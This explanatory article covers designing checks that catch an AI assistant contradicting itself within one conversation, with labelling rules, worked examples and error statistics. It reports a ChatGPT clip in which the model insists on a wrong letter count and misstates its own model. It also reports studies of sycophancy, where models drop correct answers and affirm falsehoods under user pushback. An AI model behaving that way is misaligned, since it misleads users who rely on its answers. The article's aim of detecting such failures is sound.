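# Detecting an AI assistant's contradictions within a conversation to warn users of unreliable answers

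## What the check does and the ideas it rests on

A contradiction check is software that compares an AI assistant's statements within one conversation and warns the user when two of them clash. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that generate text a fragment at a time, and their false statements read as fluently as their true ones. Researchers usually call the false ones hallucinations, a term that still has no agreed definition, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). The check looks only for self-contradictions, which are pairs of statements by the same assistant in one conversation that cannot both be true in the sense and at the time meant.

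In a recent example, a clip posted on 13 September 2026 by a content creator who goes by Husk, he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in the word "seventeen", and it answers three. Landymore (2026) quotes the rest of the exchange in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*. ChatGPT spelled the word aloud, including all four e's, then said, "Those are three e's." When Husk objected, it said three again. Its answer had not changed by about the fifth spelling, and the last answer Landymore quotes is still three.

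In the clip, ChatGPT also said that its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode was still running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand work to a stronger model but did not in this clip. The reply was not a company announcement, but it fits the design that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes, in which a voice model keeps the conversation going and passes on questions that need search or deeper reasoning. Presumably the voice model did not treat counting letters as such a question. The clip is therefore decent evidence of what people can hear from a product they talk to every day, though it is poor evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

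A contradiction check could have caught the miscount because the spelling in the reply has four e's, but the next sentence of the same reply gives the count as three. Detecting this requires only the reply and the ability to count. A cruder check that compared ChatGPT's successive answers would have raised no warning, because the answer was three all three times. Neither check would have caught the remark about GPT-6, since nothing else in the quoted exchange conflicts with it.

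### What a clash proves

A contradiction check appeals to builders mainly because it needs only the conversation, which the product already has. Fact-checking a statement requires a source of truth, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine, and a way to find the right passage in it. Sometimes there is no such passage. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) collected contradictory pairs of sentences from ChatGPT and found that Wikipedia and web search could not settle 35.2% of them.

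The check rests on the fact that if two statements A and B contradict each other, at least one is false. Their probabilities must therefore satisfy P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1, so a user who was 90% confident in each answer must lower the two figures by at least 80 percentage points in total.

When two answers contradict each other, the earlier one may be wrong, or the later one, or both, and the contradiction doesn't show which. Both statements were false in 63.1% of the ChatGPT contradictions that Mündler and colleagues examined. At that rate, a user who picked one of the two statements at random would have picked a true one about 18% of the time. These figures come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT writing encyclopedia-style text, and the rates may well differ for newer models. Still, with any model, it is a mistake to infer that one answer is right because the other is wrong, and a warning should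 not encourage users to do so.

The absence of a contradiction proves even less, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, which is called a self-consistent error. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors on which a model converges across repeated generations "stubborn hallucinations" and treats them as a blind spot of consistency-based detection in general. A user would therefore be wrong to read "no contradictions found" as confirmation that the answers are correct.

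### From two replies to a warning

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the usual adult starting dose of D, an invented drug. The assistant replies that adults start on 200 mg once a day and should take it with food. The user then asks whether they can take it in the evening. The assistant says yes and suggests taking the 400 mg starting dose an hour before bed because D can cause drowsiness.

**Extracting claims.** A claim is one checkable statement from a reply, in wording that makes sense on its own. These two replies yield five:

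1. The usual adult starting dose of D is 200 mg once a day.
2. Adults should take D with food.
3. The usual adult starting dose of D is 400 mg once a day.
4. Adults can take D an hour before bed.
5. D can cause drowsiness.

Claim 3 is the one that matters, but the assistant never stated it outright. Its second reply assumes the 400 mg dose while answering a question about timing. In *VISTA*, a system that scores the factual reliability of a dialogue turn by turn, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) instruct the extracting model to state such presuppositions explicitly and to replace pronouns with what they refer to. In their example, the sentence "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" gives two claims, that embroidery is a needlework technique and that the speaker didn't know this. They also stopped splitting replies into sentences before extraction, because doing so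 lost implied content.

**Choosing pairs.** Five claims make ten pairs, and n claims make n(n − 1)/2. The replies that annotators labelled for VISTA held 3.9 claims on average. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies has 78 claims and 3,003 pairs, and nearly all of those pairs are pointless to compare, such as a dose and a side effect. So a builder stores the claims in a running claim record and picks out pairs that concern the same property of the same thing. For D, that leaves claims 1 and 3, and perhaps claims 2 and 4, which both concern when to take the drug. Comparing claims only across replies would save more work, but it would have missed the spelling of "seventeen".

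The standard way to compare claims is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For example, with claim 1 (the 200 mg dose) as the premise, NLI should find that it entails "the usual starting dose of D is below 300 mg", contradicts claim 3, and is neutral towards claim 5, because nothing about drowsiness follows from the dose. Either a trained NLI model or a language-model judge can assign the label. A language-model judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a pair of claims, or a whole conversation, contains a contradiction.

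The label "contradiction" can apply to two statements that could both be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tells its judge to use the label when the second text is most likely false given the first. If D is a sedative, "people often take D before driving" is probably false but could be true, so the guarantee that at least one statement is false does not apply. People also disagree about the labels. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced a Stanford collection of labelled sentence pairs, prints a few examples with five people's labels each. For one example, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

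Mündler and colleagues adapted the task to detect self-contradiction. They require both sentences to come from the same model, show the judge the text that came before, and ask for a yes or no instead of one of three labels. The judge has to write out its reasoning before it answers. If one sentence gives a birth date of 15 August 1955 and the other a birth year of 1960, it states the two dates, notes that they cannot both be true, and then answers yes. The surrounding text matters for D too, because 200 mg and 400 mg might both be right if the user had mentioned a different condition between the two questions.

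**Applying a threshold.** Many comparison methods return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the user sees a warning. Suppose the two doses score 0.95, and the pair about food and bedtime scores 0.40 because people seldom eat just before bed. A threshold of 0.80 flags only the doses, while one of 0.30 also flags the second pair, which is a false alarm.

Four quantities describe how well a detector performs at a given threshold. An invented set of 1,000 conversations, 10 of which contain a real contradiction, can illustrate all four.

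- The base rate is the share of all conversations that really contain a contradiction: 10 in 1,000, or 1%. (Builders also compute it over pairs of claims, where it comes out far lower.)
- Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags. If it flags 8 of the 10, recall is 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of contradiction-free cases that the detector flags. If it flags 12 of the 990 clean conversations, the rate is about 1.2%.
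- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really contain a contradiction: 8 out of 20, or 40%.

The detector wrongly flags only about one in 80 conversations that contain no contradictions. Most of its warnings are still false, because such conversations far outnumber those with contradictions.

A base rate of 1% is roughly what one study of real conversations found. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had annotators read 800 replies from 400 conversations held in 2023. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 replies and labelled 9 of those context-conflicting, the usual term for self-contradiction in this literature. In one of the 9, the assistant set up a correct equation for the price of a bat and a ball and then simplified it incorrectly. By contrast, 157 replies conflicted with facts about the world. By those labels,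 a perfect contradiction check would have caught about 4% of the replies with hallucinations. But each conversation had only two exchanges, which left little earlier text to contradict, so the results could be quite different for longer conversations with current models.

**Warning or repairing.** For D, the product might show a note that the conversation gives two starting doses, 200 mg and 400 mg, that at least one is wrong, and that the user should check with a pharmacist. Alternatively, it can rewrite the text. Mündler and colleagues give the model the original sentence and the one that conflicts with it, and ask for a version without the disputed part. For example, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States" becomes a sentence that gives the country but no date. At least one of the conflicting details is false, so this reliably removes a falsehood, but it can also remove a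 truth. In D, it would keep the advice about bedtime and delete the dose, which the user most needs to know. Repair also works best on text the user has not yet seen. By the time the 400 mg dose appears, the user has already read the 200 mg dose and may have acted on it.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Papers use "inconsistent" and "contradictory" for at least three different comparisons, and a result for one can be badly misleading about another.

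D's two doses contradict each other, and both are the assistant's own statements, which the user has read. A check for this kind of contradiction is passive, meaning it compares only what the assistant has already said to the user. Even for this kind, definitions of self-contradiction differ between authors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* limits it to a single generated sequence. That definition would include the "seventeen" reply but, read strictly, exclude D, because its two doses come from separate replies.

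Suppose the user uploads the leaflet for D, and it gives a starting dose of 300 mg. An assistant that answers 200 mg every time never contradicts itself, but it contradicts the leaflet. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* recounts that older research on summarisation calls this an intrinsic hallucination. This case is easier for a product to handle, because if the leaflet is right, the assistant is wrong, and the product can tell the user that. Some systems combine this check with the check for self-contradiction. VISTA marks a claim as contradicted when either the reference text or an earlier verified claim refutes it, so its counts include both kinds of contradiction. Only 8 of 888 hand-labelled claims fell into this combined category, even though Lewis and colleagues had deliberately added conversations in which a model had predicted contradictions.

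The remaining comparison is among repeated samples. Language models generate words partly at random, so a product can put the user's question to the model five times and get 200, 200, 400, 200 and 200 mg. The spread suggests that the answer is uncertain, even if the user sees only one of the five. This is an active check, which means it asks the model further questions or samples more answers to see whether they agree. Husk got conflicting answers in practice. He asked GPT-Live-1 the same question about "seventeen" the day after it came out in July 2026, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported the answer as two. The answer in September was three. Both are wrong, but they come from separate conversations, so a passive check on either conversation has no access to the other.

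Mündler and colleagues describe their subject as self-contradiction, but their check is an active one. They take a sentence ChatGPT has written, blank out one detail ("He was born" followed by a gap), have the model fill the gap afresh, and compare the result with the original. In ordinary use, the model would not write this second version. They found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences this way, whereas Ren and colleagues found 9 in 800 replies by reading what users had received. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, tasks and units differ, but much of the gap probably comes from prompting for second versions. A builder who took 17.7% as the base rate for a passive check would therefore expect far more true warnings than the product will show.

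## Deciding which changes of answer to flag

Assistants often change their answers for good reasons, so anyone who builds or tests a contradiction check needs a written rule for which changes count as contradictions. The rule must be precise enough that two people labelling the same conversation usually agree.

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) gave an early definition of contradiction for language software, counting two texts as contradictory if people are extremely unlikely to consider both true at once. The annotators for *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) used a stricter rule, that the two sentences can't be true at the same time. The looser rule is fine for a warning as long as the chance that both answers are true is very small. If that chance is at most ε, then at least one answer is false with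 probability 1 − ε or more. At ε = 1%, a product can safely tell the user that at least one of the answers is wrong, but at ε = 30%, that warning could be wrong up to three times in ten.

The most usable labelling rule comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, who wrote it for a language-model judge that examines single replies about images. Adapted to a whole conversation, it comes to four questions about two passages, A and B, both of which the labeller must be able to quote:

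1. Does the assistant assert both A and B as fact, without hedging?
2. Do they concern the same property of the same thing, under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure?
3. Is it impossible, or very nearly so, for both to be true?
4. Do both still stand, with neither withdrawn and no request from the user that explains the change?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the pair is a self-contradiction. The last question excludes authorised revisions, which are changes of answer that the user asked for or that the assistant openly acknowledged. Requiring two quoted passages also excludes errors that the assistant never contradicts.

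### Testing the definition

Brackin (2026) reports in *Privacy Washing* that de Marneffe and colleagues distinguished seven types of contradiction. Negation, antonyms and mismatched numbers are visible in the wording, while the other four types require a deeper understanding of the text.

A direct denial is easy to label as a contradiction, as when the assistant says that the invented drug D interacts with alcohol and later says that it does not.

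When a number changes, the labeller needs to check units and precision. A dose of 200 mg is the same as 0.2 g, and "about 200" is compatible with 210. Sometimes the labeller also has to do arithmetic. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a reply gives the number of circles in an image as six, then lists three on the left and four on the right, which makes seven.

Two sentences that claim opposite effects can be nearly identical, as in "D increases blood pressure" and "D reduces blood pressure". The labeller should check what each sentence compares, because sentences that seem to conflict can both be true. "D reduces blood pressure" is consistent with "stopping D increases blood pressure", and a drug could raise blood pressure for an hour but lower it over a month.

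Published definitions differ on whether a shifted qualifier counts as a contradiction. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates conversations with planted flaws to test language-model judges. Its example of a subtle self-contradiction is "primary factor" changing to "one of several factors". But a primary factor can be one of several, so both phrases can be true, and the pair does not meet the definition above. The reader may still get two different impressions. Brackin calls this a pragmatic contradiction and looks for it in privacy policies. For example, a company may promise not to sell personal information and elsewhere describe disclosing it to advertising partners, which together mislead the reader even though each statement may be defensible.

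A warning that "at least one of these is wrong" would often be false for such a pair. It is better to label qualifier shifts separately and leave them out of the warning, unless one wording rules out the other. For example, "D never damages the liver" rules out "D rarely damages the liver", and "the primary factor" rules out "a minor factor".

Two statements can also contradict each other while sharing almost no wording. In one pair from the 2022 annotation instructions, Mary is on vacation in Florida and Mary is at the office, working. To see a contradiction, the labeller has to assume that both sentences describe the same moment and that her office isn't where she is on vacation. The labeller may also have to assume that two statements are about the same person. Lewis and colleagues point out that a brother who lives in the city and a brother who lives out of town may be two brothers.

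Three statements can contradict each other even when any two of them could be true together. For example, an assistant might say that a shop opens only on weekdays, that it will be open on 14 March, and that 14 March is a Saturday. This is weaker evidence against each statement than a contradiction between two statements would be, because two of the three may well be right.

People find these cases hard to label. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, had a language model write sets of three documents in which the third was meant to make the other two incompatible. Their annotators found a contradiction in only 17 of 40 sets, compared with 84 of 100 examples where the contradiction was within one document or between two. The contradictions may be subtle, as Gokul and colleagues conclude, but some of the 23 sets where annotators found none may contain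 no contradiction. In the example they print, two of the three documents are word for word the same and the third doesn't conflict with them. A first version of a product could reasonably leave out three-way contradictions.

Advice raises a different problem because a recommendation is not strictly true or false. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken assistants, lists things a model must not contradict later in a conversation, including cost estimates, historical dates, causal explanations and health advice. For product recommendations, the model must not suggest something totally different "without cause". A labeller can reword the advice as a claim, such as "laptop X suits this user best", and check whether the user has since given a reason to change it, such as a smaller budget. The list also includes shifts in tone, which may annoy users but can't make a statement false.

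### Harmless look-alikes

A test set also needs hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look like contradictions. Many arise because the user changed the request. For example, someone who asks for the adult dose of D and then for the child's dose should get two different numbers. But a changed request justifies a different answer only if it affects which answer is correct. The user's question about taking D in the evening gave the assistant no reason to double the starting dose.

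"Are you sure?" is harder to classify because it prompts the assistant to check its answer without adding information or asking for a different one. If the assistant then gives a new figure without mentioning the old one, it has withdrawn neither, and the detector should flag the pair. If it says that its first figure was wrong, it has openly corrected itself, and the change is an authorised revision.

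Other pairs differ in time or scope. For example, a city can have 2 million residents within its boundary and 3 million in its wider urban area. Wang and colleagues exempt such pairs when the reply distinguishes the conditions. When it doesn't, the labeller may be unable to tell whether the figures conflict, so the form should offer "cannot tell" as a verdict to keep guesses out of the test set.

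Stories, hypothetical cases ("if you weighed 100 kg") and questions can't contradict the assistant's factual claims, because the assistant doesn't assert them as fact. Advice for someone else, such as the user's mother, is a factual claim about a different person, so it can differ from advice for the user without contradicting it. Wang and colleagues also exempt hedged statements, so "possibly late Shang, though early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out" counts as one uncertain dating of an artefact, not two conflicting ones.

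A change of answer after a new search is harmless when the fact itself has changed, such as a football score. But new results can also show that the earlier answer was wrong when the assistant gave it. The assistant should then say so, because a user who sees only the new answer can't tell that it replaces the old one.

### Five transitions, and which to flag

Panda (2026), in *TWIST*, offers a more systematic way to sort these cases. TWIST is a proposed benchmark for software that remembers long conversations between people, and Panda's company, MindTwin, has a product of this kind. He distinguishes five "belief transitions":

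- Contradiction: two statements are incompatible and nothing in the record reconciles them. In Panda's example, Caroline says she would never move back to Europe, and thirteen sessions later she says she has started applying for jobs in Stockholm.
- Supersession: a later statement replaces an earlier one, and the record supports putting them in order. Someone who worked as a banker reports losing the job yesterday.
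- Acknowledged revision: the speaker marks the change, as in "I know I said never, but...".
- Coexistence: two facts seem to conflict, but both are true in a different scope or at a different time.
- Uncertain update: the speaker hints at a change without stating one. Caroline says she misses Sweden sometimes, especially in winter.

For detecting clashes without a prompt from the user, Panda treats Caroline's reversal as a case to flag. It treats her nostalgia and any openly acknowledged change of mind as hard negatives, which are cases that resemble clashes but should not be flagged.

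The scheme needs adapting for an assistant. Caroline is the authority on her own plans, and plans change, so each of her statements may have been true when she made it. An assistant mostly talks about things that stay the same between its replies, such as the correct starting dose of D. Panda instructs the model that vets his test items not to excuse a clash by imagining later changes that the record doesn't mention, and there is even less reason to imagine such changes for an assistant.

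Supersession needs the most care because each reply in a chat comes after another. If order alone were enough, 400 mg would supersede 200 mg and the product would never warn anyone. A builder should therefore accept a supersession only when the conversation contains a reason for it, such as a dated source or a new detail from the user, and treat an unexplained replacement as a contradiction. The product should flag contradictions, but not acknowledged revisions, coexisting facts or uncertain updates.

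People can apply the scheme, though less reliably to contradictions than to harmless cases. Panda and a second annotator labelled 200 candidate items for the only part of TWIST that exists so far, in which software checks a draft message against the record. They agreed on 61 of 62 ordinary consistent drafts and 62 of 64 hard negatives, but on only 36 of 74 contradictions. Much of the difficulty came from incomplete evidence. Both annotators marked the same 31 items as not self-contained, meaning that the quoted excerpts weren't enough to support the claim on their own. A builder can avoid some of this by showing labellers the surrounding conversation as well as the two quotations.

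### Three disputed choices

Builders disagree about whether to flag a correction that the assistant has acknowledged. Some favour a notice because the user may already have acted on the old answer or may skim past the correction, and because an apology doesn't make the new answer right. Others object that the assistant has already given the user the information a warning would contain, and that flagging corrections penalises behaviour the product should encourage. Tang and colleagues use open acknowledgement as their model of good conduct, and Wang and colleagues exempt it, as does Panda.

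A sensible compromise is to show no warning but mark the old answer as corrected, at least where someone might act on it. Panda's scheme is similar, since it exempts an acknowledged revision from flagging but still requires the software to stop treating the old belief as current. The exemption should apply only if the assistant makes clear what it is withdrawing. Saying "Sorry for the confusion" and then giving a new dose is not enough. Later going back to the withdrawn dose without comment is a new contradiction.

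Whether to flag changes of answer in visible reasoning is also disputed. Some products display the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where it may get 14, correct a mistake and end with 16. Wang and colleagues ignore reasoning that arrives separately from the answer, but record self-correction in the answer itself as a different fault. That seems right for warnings, since the reasoning is meant for trying and rejecting ideas.

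Resolved clashes may still predict errors, which is a reason to count them. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge read models' written reasoning on tasks that ask for the best explanation of some evidence. The judge separated contradictions that the model never acknowledged from backtracking, where the model recognises an error and changes direction. Both were more common in reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, unacknowledged contradictions from the first steps onward and backtracking around the middle.

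But hard questions probably cause both backtracking and wrong answers, and Salimi and colleagues did not systematically check how accurate their judge was. Some models also rarely backtrack. GPT-5.6-Luna did so in only 1 of 684 pieces of reasoning. A builder could log resolved contradictions without showing them to users, and test whether they predict errors in the product. A flag is justified, however, when the displayed working ends at 14 and the answer is 16, because the user sees two conflicting results.

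Then there are clashes that come from conflicting sources. An assistant with web search may take one figure from one page and a different figure from another. In its defence, it reported each page faithfully, and the pages may both be right. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) sorts sets of search results into five categories: agreement, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research findings, outdated information, and misinformation. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) has human labels for a collection of search queries. Among the 297 that were not simply cases of agreement, 115 had complementary information, 115 conflicting opinions, 62 outdated information and 5 misinformation. In the first two groups, 77% of the total, telling the user that one answer must be wrong would often be a mistake. (The researchers picked queries likely to produce conflicts, so the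 shares may differ in ordinary use.)

However, the user reads the assistant's replies and may never open the pages. If the assistant states both figures as fact, at least one of its statements is false, regardless of where it got them. It could have avoided the contradiction by writing that one source gives 1,280 metres and another 1,310. So the labeller should judge what the assistant asserted and record the cause separately. The product can then flag the contradiction and show the user that the sources disagree, which is more useful than a warning alone.

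### Ten labelled cases

All the exchanges below are invented. "No flag" means no contradiction warning, though the product may still do something less intrusive.

| Earlier statement | Later statement and what came between | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 9 a.m. every day. | The user asks where to park. The reply suggests arriving before "the 10 a.m. opening". | Flag | Both times are for the same museum, and the question about parking doesn't explain the change. |
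| Coffee increases the absorption of D. | Avoid coffee with D, because it reduces absorption. | Flag | The direction is reversed, even though the second claim appears only as a reason for advice. |
| This cake contains no animal products. | Whisk two eggs into the cake batter. | Flag | Eggs are an animal product, so the recipe rules out the first claim without repeating its wording. |
| Late delivery was the primary cause of the loss. | Late delivery was one of several causes. | No flag; label as a qualifier shift | A primary cause can be one of several. |
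| Posting the parcel costs €18. | The user changes the weight from 20 kg to 25 kg. The new price is €24. | No flag | The user changed a condition that affects the price. |
| The train takes three hours. | "I was wrong about the train: it takes four hours, not three." | No flag; mark the old answer as corrected | The assistant named the error and withdrew it. |
| The flat has two bedrooms. | The user asks, "Are you sure?" The reply describes three bedrooms and doesn't mention the earlier answer. | Flag | The user's doubt added no information, and both answers still stand. |
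| In a story the user asked for, the river freezes every winter. | In a geography answer, the river has never frozen. | No flag | The first statement is fiction. |
| The home team leads 1–0. | After a new search twenty minutes later, the score is 2–1. | No flag | The score changed, and each statement was true at its time. |
| The bridge is 1,280 metres long. | The bridge is 1,310 metres long. Each figure comes from a different web page, and the assistant mentions neither page. | Flag; say that the sources disagree | The assistant asserted both lengths as fact. |

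## Finding out how often assistants contradict themselves and what it says about error

The share of a product's warnings that are false depends heavily on how often the assistant contradicts itself, so it helps to estimate that rate before writing a detector. Ren and colleagues counted 9 self-contradicting replies in 800 (1.1%), but their conversations were from 2023 and had only two exchanges each. VISTA's 8 contradicted claims in 888 give a similar rate, 0.9%. The VISTA figure is a poor estimate of the rate in a current assistant, and most of its flaws bias it upwards.

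The conversations that Lewis and colleagues added as suspected contradictions made up 20 of the 140 in the annotated set. The count also includes clashes with a reference text, as when a claim makes Big Science Park an indoor laboratory and the text describes it as outdoor. In two of the four source datasets, the replies came from GPT-2 or T5, which are older than ChatGPT. (The team did run GPT-5, but to judge the replies, not to write them.)

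A contradiction check does not cover claims that merely lack evidence, and annotators marked 213 of those, about 27 for every contradicted claim. The labels also suggest that predicting contradictions is hard. Annotators confirmed a contradiction in at most 8 of the 20 conversations that the model had picked out, because they marked only 8 claims as contradicted.

How people read the replies also affects the count. Lewis and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the datasets' original labels on 26.4% of replies, and were stricter in most of these cases. They checked each reply claim by claim, which may have made them read more carefully, although their instructions also differed. Labellers who skim whole conversations may well report too low a rate.

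Neither count gives the rate of unprompted self-contradiction in long conversations with a 2025 or 2026 assistant. Scaling them up would be guesswork, because a conversation with two replies has one pair of replies to compare and a conversation with 20 has 190, but most of those pairs concern different things. A builder should measure the rate on the product's own conversations, separately for short and long ones.

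Measuring how often assistants contradict themselves takes a lot of labelling. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about 10 with a contradiction, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Reading extra conversations that look suspicious finds more examples for the same effort, but the builder then has to weight the results. Suppose a rough detector flags 200 conversations out of 10,000. Labellers read 100 of the flagged conversations and find contradictions in 40, then read 500 of the other 9,800 and find contradictions in 2. Pooling the two samples overstates the rate, giving 42 out of 600, or 7%. Weighting each sample by the size of its group gives about 80 + 39 = 119 out of 10,000, or 1.2%.

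### Answers that change when the user objects

Researchers have much more evidence on assistants changing their answers because a user disagreed. They call the underlying tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, presented a report on AI and climate information that included a large test of how models respond to challenges. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some agreed with plain falsehoods, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did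 so at the first disagreement.

The share of all challenges that succeeded was much lower than that last figure. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. If every challenged answer was correct at the start, the models abandoned about a third of them, and about a quarter of them at the first mild objection.

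The average may hide large differences between models. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the UNESCO report names only two of the 15 models and gives no results by model for this test. Illingworth then tried the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and only ChatGPT gave in, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist. This was a small test by one person, but it fits with a larger study that found wide differences between models. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes tests in which seven models were given the same false statement repeatedly in one conversation. The share of responses that affirmed it ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

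How quickly models change their answers under pushback also varies. In work presented at the language-technology conference EMNLP, researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that repeated pushback can get a chatbot to say that the Earth is flat. One of the researchers, Tianyu Jiang, says in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) that models reject the claim at first but accept it after a few turns. In the UNESCO test, most of the changes came immediately. A flat Earth is a more obvious falsehood than most mistakes about climate, which may be why the models took longer to change their answers. The University of Cincinnati says that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study, so its results may not hold for current products.

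A model can also sound as if it is giving in when it isn't. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers synthetic conversations in which a user asks a question, gets an answer and challenges it. The models validated the user in 85% of their final responses but kept their original claim in 65%, so they must have done both in at least 50%. A detector that treats friendly words about the user's objection as a withdrawal would therefore often be wrong, so it needs to check whether the claim itself has changed.

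### Which of the two answers to believe

An assistant that changes its answer after an objection may be replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The best figures on how often this happens come from two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), each model answered a trivia question, received one of four scripted kinds of pushback, and answered again. The models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct first answers with wrong ones, but only about 13% of their wrong first answers with correct ones.

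Whether the first answer or the second is more likely to be right depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Call that share a, and round the two rates to 42% and 13%. Among the changes where exactly one of the two answers is right, the first answer is the right one with probability

0.42a / (0.42a + 0.13(1 − a)).

This comes to 76% if the model's first answer is right half the time, and 97% if it is right 90% of the time. The second answer is more likely to be right than the first only when the model's first answer is right less than about 24% of the time.

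These numbers probably overstate the case for trusting the first answer in ordinary use. The script challenged right and wrong answers alike, whereas real users presumably object more often when something is wrong, and some give a good reason. So a must be the accuracy of the answers users challenge, which is likely lower than the model's overall accuracy. Larger models may also have very different rates. But the calculation is enough to rule out a product that treats the latest answer as correct without telling the user.

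It also exposes a problem with exempting authorised revisions. Suppose the assistant correctly gives the starting dose of D as 200 mg, the user wrongly objects, and the assistant replies, "You're right, I apologise, it's 400 mg." Because the assistant openly withdrew its first answer, this isn't a contradiction under the labelling rule. If the product then marks the 200 mg dose as "corrected", it presents a true answer to the user as false.

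A better approach is to separate revisions by what prompted them. If the user supplied a new fact or the assistant found a new source, "corrected" is a reasonable label. If the user only disagreed, the product should show that the answer changed and leave open which version is right. I expect this second case to matter more than unprompted contradictions, at least for users who argue with their assistants.

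### What a warning proves

When an assistant contradicts itself unprompted, there is no user objection to hint at which statement is false. Let q be the chance that both statements in a real contradiction are false. Exactly one is then true with probability 1 − q, so a user who picks at random is right with probability (1 − q)/2 and wrong at least half the time.

The value of q depends on the kind of claim. If an assistant says both "D interacts with alcohol" and "D does not interact with alcohol", one of the statements must be true, so q is zero and a random pick is wrong exactly half the time. If it gives doses of both 200 mg and 400 mg, the true dose may be neither. Users should take this possibility seriously for numbers, dates and names.

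Counting how often the assistant gave each answer doesn't help much. If it answers 200 mg twice and 400 mg once, the second 200 mg may simply repeat the first, because the model's input for each reply includes the earlier ones.

All this assumes that the contradiction is real. If only 40% of flagged pairs are real contradictions, then only those 40% are guaranteed to contain a false statement. A flag also applies only to the claims in the pair, so two conflicting doses for D don't show that the assistant is wrong about D causing drowsiness. Contradictions may cluster in subjects where a model is often wrong, which would make its other answers on those subjects less reliable too. A builder could test this by fact-checking unflagged answers from conversations with and without a flag.

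### What silence leaves open

Suppose 10% of an assistant's replies contain an error, and a check catches 3.6% of the faulty ones (the 9 in 251 from Ren and colleagues) without ever raising a false alarm. The chance of an error in an unflagged reply is then

0.10 × 0.964 / (0.10 × 0.964 + 0.90) ≈ 9.7%.

When no warning appears, the risk that a reply is faulty falls from 10% to 9.7%, a difference no user would notice. Even if the check caught half of all faulty replies, the risk would fall only to 5.3%.

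An active check can catch more errors because it doesn't have to wait for the assistant to contradict itself. But it also fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these self-consistent errors are. They first recorded the answer a model gives with randomness switched off. If it was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers with some randomness and used an NLI method to compare their meanings, treating two answers as equivalent if each entailed the other. The error counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

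A model can give the same answer in 15 samples and still sometimes answer differently. If it gives some other answer 5% of the time, all 15 samples will match with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. This hardly matters for a product, since sampling more than 15 answers to every question would be impractical for most products.

Tan and colleagues ran the test on trivia and science questions with nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

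This means that consistency checks can catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. For example, if a small model made 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one made 5 and 10, the large model would be far more accurate, but the share of errors that resampling could expose would fall from 75% to 33%. The models in the study date from 2024, and current assistants may not follow the same trend, particularly when they search the web before answering.

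### How well detectors find repeated errors

Tan and colleagues also tested several error detectors, which score each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to give right answers higher error scores than wrong ones.

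For example, suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common errors are, so a builder can't work out from it what share of warnings will be false.

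The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How widely the meanings of sampled answers spread | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
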